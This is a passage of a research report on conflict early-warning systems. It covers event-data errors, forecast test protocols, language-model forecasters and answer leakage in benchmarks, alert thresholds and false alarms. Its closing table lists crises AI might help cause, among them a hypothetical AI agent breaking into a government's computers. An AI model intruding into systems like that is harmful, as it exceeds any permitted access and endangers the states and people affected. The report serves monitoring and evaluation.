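The results for escalation alone are less striking. Average precision for forecasting escalation one month ahead was 0.60, but 51 percent of the test cases were escalations, so a random ranking would have scored about 0.51. For de-escalation, the score was 0.45, against a base rate of 33 percent. The 25 pairs were the ones with the most coverage, so the results don't show how well the method would work for pairs with little coverage.

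### Past violence as a competitor

Forecasts based only on past violence have also improved. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, von der Maase (2025) trained a neural network only on UCDP's past death counts for squares about 55 km across in Africa and the Middle East. The network learned how violence spreads and persists, and forecast it up to 36 months ahead. Over a three-year test period, its forecasts matched or beat the best earlier ones, including some from models that also used protests, geography and economic data. Protests may still be useful as a warning sign, but a researcher who compares event data with a crude measure of past violence will probably overstate the data's value.

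Competitions provide the strictest tests because nobody knows the outcomes in advance. PRIO reports that 13 teams entered 23 models in the latest VIEWS challenge. They had to forecast monthly conflict deaths in each country from July 2024 to June 2025, assigning probabilities to a range of possible death counts. According to *Forecasting Densities of Fatalities from State-based Conflicts using Observed Markov Models* (2024), which describes one of the entries, the organisers stored the forecasts before the period began, then scored them month by month as UCDP released new data.

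*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes the entries to a conflict forecasting competition and the simple benchmarks for judging them. One family of benchmarks just resamples recent violence, and Croicu and von der Maase report that most models in such competitions cannot beat it. Ranking the models cannot isolate the value of event data, because the entries differ in their methods as well as their data. The organisers could measure that value by asking each team that uses event data to submit a second version of its model without them.

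### A test protocol

A good test of event data starts with a strong persistence baseline, which forecasts that the recent level or trend of violence will continue. Hegre, Allansson and colleagues (2019), in *ViEWS*, describe one simple ingredient, a score that halves with every year of peace:

score = 2^(−*m* ÷ 12)

Here *m* is the number of months since the last violence. The score is 1 during a conflict, 0.5 after one year of peace and 0.25 after two. The tester should add recent death counts and violence in neighbouring areas.

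The tester then trains the same model twice, with and without the event data, and tunes both versions with equal care. If the tester also changed the algorithm, it would be impossible to tell which change mattered. If the event data help, the tester can train a third version that replaces the real event counts with those from another province or period, and any gain that remains did not come from the events.

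Both versions should train only on earlier periods and forecast later ones, moving forward a month at a time. At each step, they should use only the data available at the time, taken from saved releases. ViEWS made its October 2018 forecasts with UCDP data up to August, for example, so a realistic test would leave the same gap. Chiba and Gleditsch note that the public version of ICEWS, when first released in 2015, omitted the most recent 12 months. Forecasters relying on that version could not have used the recent events that made the data attractive for early warning.

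The outcome should come from a different dataset, ideally one that does not depend on the same news. The tester should also report results for onset separately from those for continuing conflict, which is much easier to forecast. Forecasts using Mueller and Rauh's topics had an AUC of 0.92 for whether a country would be in armed conflict the next year, but 0.77 for whether a new conflict would begin. The tester should score poorly covered countries separately as well. The invented results below show how an overall score can hide such differences.

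| Average precision | All cases | Onsets | Onsets in poorly covered countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence baseline | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Baseline with event data | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.04 |

Event data seem to improve forecasts only slightly when all cases are scored together. They more than double the score for onsets, but they do not help in the countries where other warnings are scarcest. The protest model in ViEWS may have had the same weakness. Hegre and colleagues found that it assigned a low risk to the Central African Republic and Chad, although both are prone to conflict. Protests there may have been rare, or the data may have included few of them.

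Some scores are not sensitive enough to compare forecasts of rare events. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 or 0. In Chiba and Gleditsch's data from 1996 to 2012, every onset model had a Brier score of 0.002. Onsets of each type occurred in about 0.2 percent of country-months, so forecasting a 0.2 percent risk for every country every month would have scored about the same. Average precision is more useful if the tester also reports the base rate.

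Finally, the tester needs a margin of error for the difference in scores between the two versions. One method is to draw countries at random, with repeats, until the sample is as large as the original, recalculate both scores, and do this a thousand times. If the version with event data scores better in only 700 of the samples, the gain could easily be chance. The method samples whole countries because the months within a country are not independent. A tester who tries 20 ways of counting events should also choose one before looking at the final test period, since the one that scores best in that period may do so by luck.

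### Which data errors change forecasts

Most of the errors in event data are well documented, but their effects on forecasts are not.

| Error | Evidence that it changes forecasts |
|---|---|
| Drift in the counts | Chiba and Gleditsch's models fitted past data better with a time trend; the effect on later forecasts is unclear |
| False records | They distort estimates of what drives conflict; the loss in forecast accuracy is unknown |
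| Duplicates | No direct comparison of forecasts before and after removal |
| Wrong locations | Little visible harm over eight years in Colombia; weekly local forecasts remain untested |
| Unreported violence | It can hide failed forecasts, because the outcome data miss the same events |

The evidence on drift is the strongest, but the effect of drift may depend on how large the break in the data is. Chiba and Gleditsch suspected that ICEWS had collected its data differently before 2001, so they repeated their analysis using only the later years. The results changed little, and the event data were no more useful.

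The poor result for GDELT in the ViEWS competition is harder to interpret. False records, duplicates, wrong locations and the faulty weights could all have contributed, or GDELT may have repeated information already in the UCDP and ACLED variables. Even a year spent improving GDELT's locations might therefore not improve the forecasts.

Researchers could find out fairly cheaply which errors matter before trying to fix them. They could take a carefully checked dataset, such as ACLED's protest records for a few well-covered countries, and confirm that it improves a forecast. They would then add a different error to each of three copies, moving 15 percent of provincial events to the capital in the first, copying the most prominent events ten times in the second, and gradually raising the share of events recorded in the third. Retraining the model on each copy would show how much each error reduces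 accuracy. If the misplaced events barely reduce it and the gradual rise reduces it a great deal, the money should go into tracking sources instead of locating events.

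## Using language models to forecast conflict

Besides coding news stories, a language model can make the forecast itself. For example, an aid agency might want to know whether deaths in South Sudan will rise next month. The agency can ask the model to answer from memory, using only what it learned in training, or it can add recent event counts to the prompt. It can also use an agent, a model that runs its own searches and reads news stories and databases before giving a probability. *Do Large Language Models Know Conflict?* (2025) was an early study comparing forecasts that GPT-4 and Llama 2 made from memory with forecasts they made using retrieved news and indicators. A model answering from memory has no information about last week, so its failures are weak evidence about what an agent could do.

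### Articles per event

A model trained mostly on web text probably has far more training data about some wars than others. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) measures the difference by dividing GDELT's count of conflict-related articles by ACLED's count of events in 22 countries. From January 2020 to February 2026, the ratio was 0.29 articles per event for Myanmar and 63.9 for Israel. Ukraine had the most articles, 1.1 million, but only 4.2 per event, because ACLED recorded 266,664 events there.

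The ratio of articles to conflict events is a rough guide to the text a model was trained on. It counts web links, so every reprint adds an article. Poland and Belarus rank among the best-covered countries partly because they had almost no conflict events. The ratio also depends on ACLED's coverage. If a new local partner doubles the events ACLED records in a country, the ratio falls by half, even if newspapers publish just as much as before.

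### A test of 660 forecasts

Nemkova then asked two models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o, whether deaths in each country over a 30-day period would exceed 130 percent of a recent two-week baseline. The test used the last 30 months for each country, which gave 660 cases, including 132 escalations. In one version, the models received only the country's name and the dates. In another, they also received three monthly ACLED event counts.

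The comparison model was a logistic regression trained on earlier months. It used eleven features of the previous 30 days, such as total deaths and whether violence was rising, but not the country's name. The table gives F1 scores for countries grouped by articles per event.

| | Up to 2 articles | 2 to 10 articles | Over 10 articles | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalations | 53 | 74 | 5 | 132 |
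| Always answer yes | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama, from memory | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, from memory | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama, with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4o, with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting. The results for individual countries support this, especially for Llama. They imply that Llama gave the same answer for all 30 months in 18 of the 22 countries, and GPT-4o in 14, which means the models could not have warned of a change in those countries.

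The language models were given only a name and a date, whereas the regression had last month's deaths, so its lead mostly shows the value of recent data. The overall gap of 0.028 between the regression and Llama is small and could easily be chance. In the poorly covered countries, the two were level, and neither beat answering yes every time. The regression was still more useful, because it caught 34 of the 53 escalations with 117 alerts, while Llama sent an alert in all 210 cases.

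The best-covered countries had five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel. The regression predicted all five and GPT-4o predicted none. With so few cases, a method that predicts all five could still have a true recall of only about 50 percent.

Uneven news coverage is also only one possible explanation for the models' answers. Llama predicted escalation every month for both Israel, which had the most articles per event, and Myanmar, which had the fewest. It never predicted escalation for Colombia or Lebanon. A country's reputation for war fits this pattern better than its press coverage does. Nemkova acknowledges that the test cannot establish a cause.

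### Why event counts lowered the scores

Nemkova argues that the language models failed to interpret the event counts, since a regression did well with ACLED data. However, the regression had different data. To forecast April, it used deaths and events from March, while the language models got event counts for December, January and February and no death counts, although the question was about deaths.

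As F1 fell in the poorly covered countries, Llama's errors also shifted from false alarms toward missed escalations. With event counts, it sent 70 alerts instead of 210. The share of correct alerts rose from 25 to 30 percent, about the same as the regression's 29 percent, but Llama now missed 32 of the 53 escalations. GPT-4o's alerts, however, became less accurate there. Results also varied widely by country. With event counts, GPT-4o's F1 in Myanmar rose from 0.18 to 0.75, though on only three escalations, while both models missed all seven escalations in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

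Both models date from 2024, and the test did not include reasoning models, worked examples or search. The test is good evidence against using those two models in this way, but it cannot show whether a current model would beat the regression if the prompt included last month's deaths. No one seems to have published a rerun of these cases with the strongest models of late 2026.

### Richer evidence and combined forecasts

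Nemkova and Indukuri (2026), in *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?*, gave the same two models much more information, including 60 days of ACLED statistics, economic indicators and the forecasts of two machine-learning models. They tested 310 cases in Ethiopia, Myanmar, Somalia, Sudan and Ukraine, 65 of which escalated over the following 14 days.

Llama had an F1 score of 0.278 when it answered once and 0.297 when it could review its answer freely. The score rose to 0.379 when Llama had to name the main source of uncertainty, such as conflicting reports, and then received an instruction suited to that problem. Answering yes every time would score 2 × 65 ÷ (310 + 65), or 0.347, so the first two methods did worse than a rule that uses no evidence, and the third did only slightly better.

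A language model that forecasts badly alone can still improve a statistical forecast if it picks up something the statistics miss. Here is an invented example with five provinces:

| Province | Violence rises? | Statistical forecast | Language model | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 20% | 90% | 33% |
| B | no | 20% | 90% | 33% |
| C | no | 20% | 90% | 33% |
| D | no | 20% | 20% | 20% |
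| E | no | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | | 0.160 | 0.342 | 0.149 |

The combined forecast moves part of the way from the statistical forecast towards the language model's:

combined = statistical + *w* × (language model − statistical)

Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, show how to find the best weight *w*. Let *M* be the average of the statistical forecast's error (forecast minus outcome) multiplied by the disagreement between the two forecasts, and let *A* be the average squared disagreement. Then

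best *w* = −*M* ÷ *A*

improvement in Brier score = *M*² ÷ *A*

In the example, *M* is −0.056 and *A* is 0.294, so *w* is 0.19 and the Brier score improves by 0.011. If the language model had disagreed just as strongly but at random, *M* would be close to zero and the model would not improve the score.

Tiwari and colleagues tried a more elaborate version on real questions, learning the weights from questions already settled. They used four older open models, which answered from memory. On 72 questions about ACLED events, the statistical forecast had a Brier score of 0.155 and the combination 0.149. The improvement is encouraging, but its margin of error includes zero. Across all 4,974 questions in the study, the models added only about half as much when they saw the existing forecast before making their own, so an operator should collect the language model's forecast first.

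### How outcomes leak into tests

The quickest way to test a forecaster is to use past events, but a language model may already have access to the outcomes. *Hindcast* (Ye, Dineen and colleagues, 2026) describes how an outcome can leak through the model's training data or through a search that returns a page written after the event. Either leak can make a model look good at forecasting when it is only recalling or looking up the answer.

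Telling a model to ignore what it has learned does not fully stop it from using that knowledge. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only knowledge from before 2023, and compared questions settled before the models' training ended with questions settled later. The instruction closed 48 percent of the gap in accuracy overall, but only 33 percent for politics and geopolitics, perhaps because major political events appear so often in the training text.

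The later questions could have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier, scored 0.204. On questions too recent for either model's training data, DeepSeek had no such advantage.

Date-filtered web searches also often leak the answers to forecasting questions. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched Google for 393 questions with known outcomes, using its date filter to exclude pages dated after each question opened. For 41 percent of the questions, at least one result still revealed the answer. For a question about North Korean missile launches, the filter let through a database first published in 2017 that its editors had kept updating,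 and a 2016 article with a sidebar link to news of a 2023 launch.

Pages that leaked later information greatly improved a model's forecasts. On 93 questions with at least one such page, the model had a Brier score of 0.108 when it read pages with strong leaks and 0.242 when it read only pages without leaks. It scored 0.244 with no pages at all, so the pages without leaks hardly helped.

Event databases can leak in the same way when they add or revise past events, so testing an agent also requires saved releases of the database.

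### Frozen archives and questions about the future

*Hindcast* keeps models from finding outcomes through search by letting them read only a frozen archive of Reddit posts written before a chosen date. FutureSearch offers 1,417 questions about events from October to December 2025, written before the outcomes were known, with saved research for each. Both let testers compare many agents on the same material. But a model trained in late 2026 may have learned the outcomes of those 2025 questions, so testers must keep adding newer ones.

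Asking about future events avoids both kinds of leak, because the outcomes cannot yet appear in training text or on web pages. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built on this principle. It releases new questions every two weeks, collects forecasts and scores them as events unfold. The drawback is that collecting enough outcomes can take years. Nemkova's four best-covered countries had five escalations in 30 months, so at that rate a live test on those countries alone would need 25 years to collect 50.

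### What ForecastBench shows about conflict

ForecastBench takes some questions from prediction markets and generates others from datasets, including ACLED. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives one of the two ACLED templates, which would produce questions such as whether Mali will have more battles in the 30 days before 1 March than its 30-day average over the past year. The paper criticises such templates for testing predictions of a few narrow time series rather than general judgement.

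The template is also a weak test of early warning because a country can exceed its yearly average while an old war continues. A forecaster can therefore answer correctly without predicting the start of a conflict. Reporting delays can also make the answer a false "no" at first, because ACLED's latest counts are incomplete when ForecastBench first settles a question. ForecastBench updates its answers as the data change.

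According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026), several AI systems' scores on the benchmark are statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. On the dataset questions, AI had caught up by May.

The comparison uses human forecasts from 2024, which the institute adjusts statistically for question difficulty. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this human baseline has not been updated. Good Judgment has a stake in the result because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute itself acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

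The market questions have a different limitation, because entrants can see the market price. In *The Copier Line* (2026), Dominus found that none of 527 forecasters, human or AI, reliably beat the price they were given. A high score on those questions may therefore depend a good deal on the market price.

None of these results shows that a system can match superforecasters on conflict in particular. The dataset score combines ACLED questions with others about share prices, French temperatures and Wikipedia pages, so a system could match superforecasters overall and still be worse at forecasting battles.

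### Agents that search before forecasting

Leading systems differ in how they search and combine forecasts. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds report in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that xAI gave its Grok model search tools and averaged eight forecasts. The company Cassi split each question into smaller ones, filtered the search results for relevance and date, and combined forecasts from several models. *ForecastAgentSearch* (2026) proposes choosing agents for each question by specialty, such as oil markets or religious tensions.

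*Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an agent in more detail. At each step, the agent records a probability, the evidence for and against, and what it still needs to find out. It then searches, reads a page, queries a database or submits its forecast. It takes at most ten steps, and Murphy averages the forecasts from five separate runs.

With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the agent had a Brier score of about 0.14 on 200 dataset questions from late 2025, compared with about 0.17 for a baseline without a language model. That baseline predicted only the usual rate of yes answers for each type of question and ignored recent violence, so it is much easier to beat than a good persistence baseline. Only 40 of the 200 questions came from ACLED, and the agent had to rely on web search for those.

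The outcomes of these past questions were already known, so Murphy needed safeguards against leaked answers. The system filtered searches by date, used a second model to remove pages with later information, cut off the databases at the forecast date and blocked pages likely to contain the answer. Another model checked the remaining results and found later information in only 1.5 percent of them. But those results affected 14 of the 76 questions that used web search, and a single page can be enough to reveal the answer.

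Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Murphy spent about $250 on 400 questions, or roughly 63 cents each. At that price, weekly forecasts for 1,000 provinces would cost about $625 a week.

*MIRAI* (2024) tests agents more directly on event data. The agents use tools to query past events and news, then predict events between countries in a cleaned version of GDELT. Since GDELT also supplies the outcomes, a high score could again come from predicting news coverage. There seem to be no published *MIRAI* results for the strongest current models.

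*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) comes closer to the work of a crisis analyst. It tested models on the 2026 war in the Middle East, which began after the models' training had ended. At each of 11 moments between 27 February and 6 March, the models received only the news available at the time. They were more reliable on economic and logistical questions than on ambiguous politics involving many actors. They first predicted that the war would be contained quickly, but moved away from this forecast as the war spread.

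The researchers chose those moments because they proved important. A warning system also has to handle tense weeks after which nothing happens, and a study of one war cannot show how often the models would raise false alarms.

### News coverage enters twice

News coverage affects both what a model learns about a country in training and the event counts in its prompt. If armed groups drive reporters out of a remote province, the event counts fall, and the model may have too little training data on the province to correct for the drop. An agent that searches for recent news will also find very little. The counts, the model and the search all point to calm because of the same gap in coverage, so their agreement should not make anyone more confident that the province is calm.

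An operator can estimate how much a forecast depends on the model's memory by changing the country's name while keeping the event counts the same. If a model gives a 60 percent risk when the label is Somalia and 15 percent when it is Poland, the name accounts for 45 points. Some of that difference may be justified, since knowing that Australia was unlikely to have a civil war would have prevented the false signal from the Cronulla riots. To test whether the model's memory helps, the operator can collect forecasts of future events with and without the country's name, then compare their accuracy separately for well-covered and poorly covered countries. For poorly covered countries, the outcomes should come from local monitors where possible.

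## Setting alert thresholds and handling false alarms

Statistical models and language models both give their forecasts as probabilities, so someone has to decide how high a probability should trigger action. The right threshold depends on how burdensome a response would be and how much harm it could prevent, so one system may need several thresholds.

### Weighing the cost of acting against the loss

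Suppose a response costs *C*, a conflict would cause a loss of *L*, and the response has a chance *e* of preventing it. If *p* is the probability of conflict, acting pays off on average when

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

The avoidable loss is *e* × *L*, so the threshold is *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*).

In *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention*, Mueller and Rauh (2021) assume that a conflict costs $100 billion and that a month of preventive action costs $1 billion and works one time in four. The rule then gives a threshold of 1 ÷ (0.25 × 100), or 4 percent. If action works only one time in twenty, the threshold rises to 20 percent. The cheapest thresholds for their own forecasts for 2005 to 2020 were similar, at 4.7 percent and about 20 percent.

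The assumed loss matters just as much. Mueller and Rauh count any death from armed conflict as an outbreak if the country was previously at peace, even briefly. An average loss of $100 billion seems far too high for outbreaks defined this broadly, since Mueller and Rauh cite an estimate that Syria's civil war cost $226 billion in lost output up to 2016. An average loss of $10 billion would raise the threshold from 4 percent to 40 percent.

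The rule also appears in another form, which is easy to misuse. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026), a paper on cybersecurity alerts, gives it as

threshold = cost of a false alarm ÷ (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

In the first example, a miss costs $24 billion, which is the avoidable $25 billion minus the $1 billion saved by not responding. The threshold is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 24), again 4 percent. An operator who entered the full $100 billion as the cost of a miss would get a threshold of about 1 percent, and many of the resulting responses would cost more than they saved.

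### How many alerts are right

Suppose a system with a recall of 80 percent monitors 170 countries, each with a 0.5 percent chance of a new conflict in any month. Mueller and Rauh found a risk of roughly 0.5 percent in countries two years after their last violence, compared with almost 40 percent just after violence ends. The table shows a year of alerts at two false-alarm rates, meaning the share of quiet country-months in which the system sends an alert.

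| | False-alarm rate of 5% | False-alarm rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| New conflicts | 10.2 | 10.2 |
| Correct alerts | 8.2 | 8.2 |
| False alerts | 101.5 | 203.0 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 7.4% | 3.9% |

Noisy data could cause the higher false-alarm rate, for example by recording protests in Hong Kong as happening in Britain. The system would still catch the same conflicts, but users would have to deal with nearly twice as many alerts.

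When 7.4 percent of alerts are right, responding to every alert is worthwhile only if the avoidable loss is at least 13 times the cost of a response. At 3.9 percent, the loss must be at least 26 times the cost. The figures below are invented.

| Response | Cost | Avoidable loss | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An analyst reads the reports and calls local contacts | $1,000 | $100,000 | 1% |
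| An aid agency updates its evacuation plan and checks supplies | $20,000 | $400,000 | 5% |
| The agency moves food and medicine closer | $500,000 | $5 million | 10% |
| The agency evacuates its staff | $2 million | $5 million | 40% |

An average alert justifies the first two responses at the lower false-alarm rate, but only the first at the higher rate. If each alert takes a day to check, the higher rate also increases the work from 110 days a year to 211. Alerts that barely cross the threshold have a lower probability than the average alert, so operators should compare each alert's probability with the value in the last column.

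Each response also needs time. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) presents a model for intelligence analysts in which every alert level corresponds to a response planned in advance, with its own cost and minimum lead time. An alert that arrives too late for the response counts as a miss, so the analyst can wait for better evidence only while there is still time to respond. If an evacuation takes two weeks, a forecast that reaches 40 percent three days before the fighting comes too late for it.

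### Whether 10 percent means 10 percent

The cost rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated, so that conflict follows about 10 percent of the 10 percent forecasts, about 20 percent of the 20 percent forecasts, and so on. AUC does not measure calibration. Halving every forecast leaves the ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged, but it can push real crises below the alert threshold. Calibration alone is not enough, because a system that forecasts the base rate for every country every month is well calibrated but useless for deciding where to act.

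A common way to lose calibration is to train a model on data from which someone has removed most of the peaceful months. The operator can correct for this using odds, the probability of conflict divided by the probability of peace:

corrected odds = model's odds × peaceful months per onset in training ÷ peaceful months per onset in reality

A forecast of 50 percent has odds of 1. Correcting it with the ratios from Herlé's study, 11 and 5,010, gives odds of 11 ÷ 5,010, or a probability of about 0.2 percent. An agency that took the 50 percent literally would evacuate its staff over this much smaller risk.

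To check calibration, the operator groups past forecasts of similar size and compares each group's average forecast with how often conflict followed. This takes many forecasts, because even with 200 independent forecasts of 5 percent, anything from about 4 to 16 onsets would be consistent with good calibration.

Pedersen (2026), in *CERES*, describes a food-crisis warning system that publishes its forecasts before the outcomes are known. Every week it makes new 90-day forecasts for 43 countries, using ACLED's conflict data among other inputs. Pedersen, whose company sells subscriptions to the system, presents calibration as a goal that the system has not yet been shown to meet. He planned to test it once there were at least 500 forecasts. The system produces that many in 12 weeks, but a country's 12 forecasts cover largely the same period, so one famine could make all 12 look right. The 500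 forecasts therefore provide much less evidence than 500 independent ones would.

CERES sends its highest alert when the probability of a food emergency reaches 50 percent, or when at least three warning signs, such as drought and conflict, are unusually high together. Pedersen says the thresholds favour recall because a missed crisis is worse than a false alarm. But under the cost rule, a 50 percent threshold suits a response that costs half of the avoidable loss, so it is too high for most cheap precautions. Pedersen expects more than half of the highest alerts to prove right. The share could be lower even if the forecasts were perfectly calibrated, because three high warning signs can trigger an alert whatever the probability.

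### Showing a range and a data-quality note

Provinces with the same expected death toll can face very different risks. Suppose one province will almost certainly have 10 deaths next month, while another has a 99 percent chance of none and a 1 percent chance of 1,000. Both have an expected toll of about 10, but the first needs medical supplies and the second needs a contingency plan for an unlikely disaster.

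*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026) forecasts a full range of possible death tolls for small areas of Africa and the Middle East. UCDP recorded violence in less than 0.4 percent of monthly observations for these areas from 1990 to 2017, so the most likely toll is nearly always zero, and a forecast that gave only that number would miss almost every danger. The method first estimates the chance of any deaths, then how many there might be.

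The probability needs a range too. CERES adds random noise to its inputs 2,000 times and reports the middle 90 percent of the results. Pedersen warns that this understates the uncertainty, partly because it treats drought and poor vegetation as unrelated. When fewer than three of the six inputs are available, CERES adds more noise and marks the forecast as low-coverage. This is better than withholding the forecast, since a country that stops producing data may be in trouble.

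A useful alert might read, "6 percent chance of armed conflict within three months, range 2 to 15 percent; a local source of protest reports closed in March." If the threshold for a response is 5 percent, the range extends to both sides of it, so a phone call to learn more could change the decision. The alert includes the closure because a recent fall in recorded protests may reflect the lost source rather than fewer protests.

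### Checks before passing on an alert

In the earlier example of a province with a misread football preview and a much-reprinted protest story, an analyst who read the stories would immediately see that one was about football. Counting independent sources would reduce the six protest records to one. The analyst should then rerun the model on the corrected counts to see how far the probability falls.

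Next, the analyst checks the log of changes to sources and software to see whether the rise began on the day a new outlet or coding model came into use. If it did, the analyst can count the events again without that change.

The last check is to look for evidence outside the news. A local contact might mention three village protests that no reporter covered, which would mean the alert was wrong about the clash but right about unrest in the province. UNSSC, the UN's staff college, notes in its account of a panel at the June 2026 Data for Peace conference that analysts may know of tensions through local relationships before any dataset shows them. Weapons data is another possible source. Khotcholava (2026), in *Unlocking the potential of weapons data to prevent conflict*, argues that a build-up of illicit weapons can be an early sign of conflict.

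If these checks remove 60 percent of the false alerts in the 170-country example and wrongly remove 10 percent of the correct ones, the share of alerts that are correct doubles to about 15 percent, but recall falls from 80 to 72 percent. Reviewers should also check some places with no alert, because reviewing alerts alone cannot reveal missed crises. A lack of signals can also be informative. Blum and Paté-Cornell conclude that the Japanese fleet's radio silence before Pearl Harbor carried considerable information, which people misread at the time.

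### Whether analysts defer to the software

A human check is worth little if the analyst accepts the computer's output without question, a tendency known as automation bias. There seems to be no published study of how often conflict analysts do this. The nearest evidence concerns policymakers and suggests that they are reluctant to rely on algorithms. *The Future of Conflict Early Warning* (Schvitz, Corbane and colleagues, 2025) reports on an EU workshop where speakers described resistance to algorithmic decision-making among policymakers. In a survey of participating policymakers, most regularly used quantitative data but few used AI tools. They cited poor access, lack of training and doubts about data quality.

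Policymakers' distrust of forecasts is weak evidence of how busy analysts will treat repeated alerts. *Applying AI to Strategic Warning* (Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy, 2025) recommends that analysts treat model outputs as data points to compare with other evidence, not as finished intelligence. That is sensible, but an instruction alone may not change what analysts do.

An operator can measure analysts' deference to the model by asking them to write down their own probability before they see the model's. The operator can then check how far they move towards the model's probability and whether moving makes them more accurate. The operator can also add test alerts, some built from known data errors and some from real past crises, and remove them before any alerts leave the team. Both kinds are necessary because, when 93 percent of alerts are false, an analyst can be right 93 percent of the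 time by rejecting every one.

### The gap between warning and action

Rød, Gåsste and Hegre (2024) found in *A review and comparison of conflict early warning systems* that the systems varied considerably in their key parameters but overlapped significantly in the countries they placed at highest risk. That overlap may give users little new information. In Mueller and Rauh's data, almost 90 percent of outbreaks came within two years of earlier violence, so any system that uses a country's recent history will flag many of the same places. Rød and colleagues also called for more open data and code, which would help users see whether two systems reached the same result independently.

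Better warnings have not closed the gap between warning and action. Uppsala University's *Agenda, Tuesday 16 June (Stockholm)*, from the 2026 Data for Peace conference, lists a Danish Refugee Council panel on why humanitarian systems still struggle to act even as warnings become more credible and timely. NYU CIC's *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace*, the conference report, covers the trust, accountability and political will that action requires. According to Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems*, the missing element is actions and funds agreed before the warning arrives.

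False alarms partly explain why governments are reluctant to act on early warnings. Mueller and Rauh (2016), in *Why we fail to prevent civil wars*, calculated that a good yearly forecast would have to issue about 12 warnings for each correct one to catch 90 percent of new civil wars. They estimate that waiting until the fighting starts only reduces the number of interventions needed per war prevented from five to three, and prevention is much harder by then.

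The EU's security research institute recommends choosing the options for early action before choosing the analysis (EUISS, 2024). An agency that plans to move food, for example, would then choose a forecast period and a threshold to suit that response.

### Fixed triggers or expert judgement

Some aid programmes release money automatically when a forecast crosses a threshold. ODI, a British think tank, says this works for river floods because their timing and path are predictable and the state and markets usually keep functioning. Bond (2025), a network of British aid organisations, argues that conflict lacks such consistent indicators, so insisting on fixed triggers can mean missing the time to act. It favours the approach of the Start Fund, an emergency aid fund that relies on risk analysis and agreement among experts.

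Automatic triggers are also hard to trust with event data because adding a new source can push a count over the threshold even when the violence hasn't changed. But without a threshold fixed in advance, people can always claim afterwards that the warning was clear, or that it was never strong enough to require action. Anticipation Hub's *Scaling Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement (AHEAD)* describes how the Danish Refugee Council uses both community warnings and a model that forecasts displacement three to four months ahead to inform pre-agreed triggers.

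For most systems built on event data, a fixed threshold could trigger cheap responses automatically and set a deadline for deciding on expensive ones. Experts could still act below the threshold if they recorded their reasons at the time.

### When a warning changes the outcome

A warning that leads to successful prevention looks like a false alarm. If responses prevented a quarter of the conflicts that the 170-country system correctly predicts, its measured precision would fall from 7.4 to 5.6 percent and its recall from 80 to 75 percent, even though the forecasts were as good as before. If they prevented all of these conflicts, both scores would be zero. A model retrained on these outcomes would also associate the warning signs with peace and give lower probabilities the next time they appeared.

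Schvitz and colleagues report calls to document cases in which early warning led to action, and to build databases of past interventions. A collection of successes alone would be misleading, because some of those countries would have stayed peaceful anyway. The database should also include warnings that nobody acted on, including those followed by peace. Even then, simply comparing outcomes with and without action can make good responses look harmful, because agencies tend to act where the danger is greatest.

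A threshold fixed in advance allows a fairer comparison. If an agency responds to every forecast of at least 5 percent, cases just above the threshold should be much like cases just below it, apart from the response. A lower rate of conflict just above the threshold would suggest that the response works. But if the response cut the rate from 5 percent to 2.5 percent, the agency would need about 900 independent cases on each side to have a good chance of detecting the difference. If the agency can afford to respond to only half of the borderline cases, choosing them by lottery gives an even fairer comparison, though it needs just as many cases.

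Either method depends on records that nobody can rewrite later. CERES keeps its forecasts in a public log that does not allow edits or deletions, so its operator cannot quietly drop the failures. Analysts cannot tell a false alarm from a prevented crisis using forecasts alone, so each entry should also record who received the alert, what they decided and why, and what they did before the forecast period ended.

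## Monitoring crises that AI helps to cause

AI can help to cause a crisis in several ways, and each would look different in event data. Workers may protest over jobs they lost to AI, someone may use it to fake an attack during a confrontation, an AI agent may break into a government's computers, or an army may use AI to choose targets.

| Case | Likely record | When it would appear |
|---|---|---|
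| Workers march against layoffs they blame on AI | A demonstration: CAMEO 141, PROTEST in POLECAT, peaceful protest in ACLED | Hours to days after the march |
| A fake report describes a missile strike | A strike that never took place (CAMEO category 19, fight), then real threats or denials | Within hours |
| An AI agent breaks into a government's computers | Often nothing at first; later, a government criticising a company (CAMEO category 11, disapprove) | When someone makes the breach public |
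| An army bombs a target that AI helped to choose | An ordinary air strike, in UCDP only if someone dies | The strike within days or weeks; AI's part in it much later or never |

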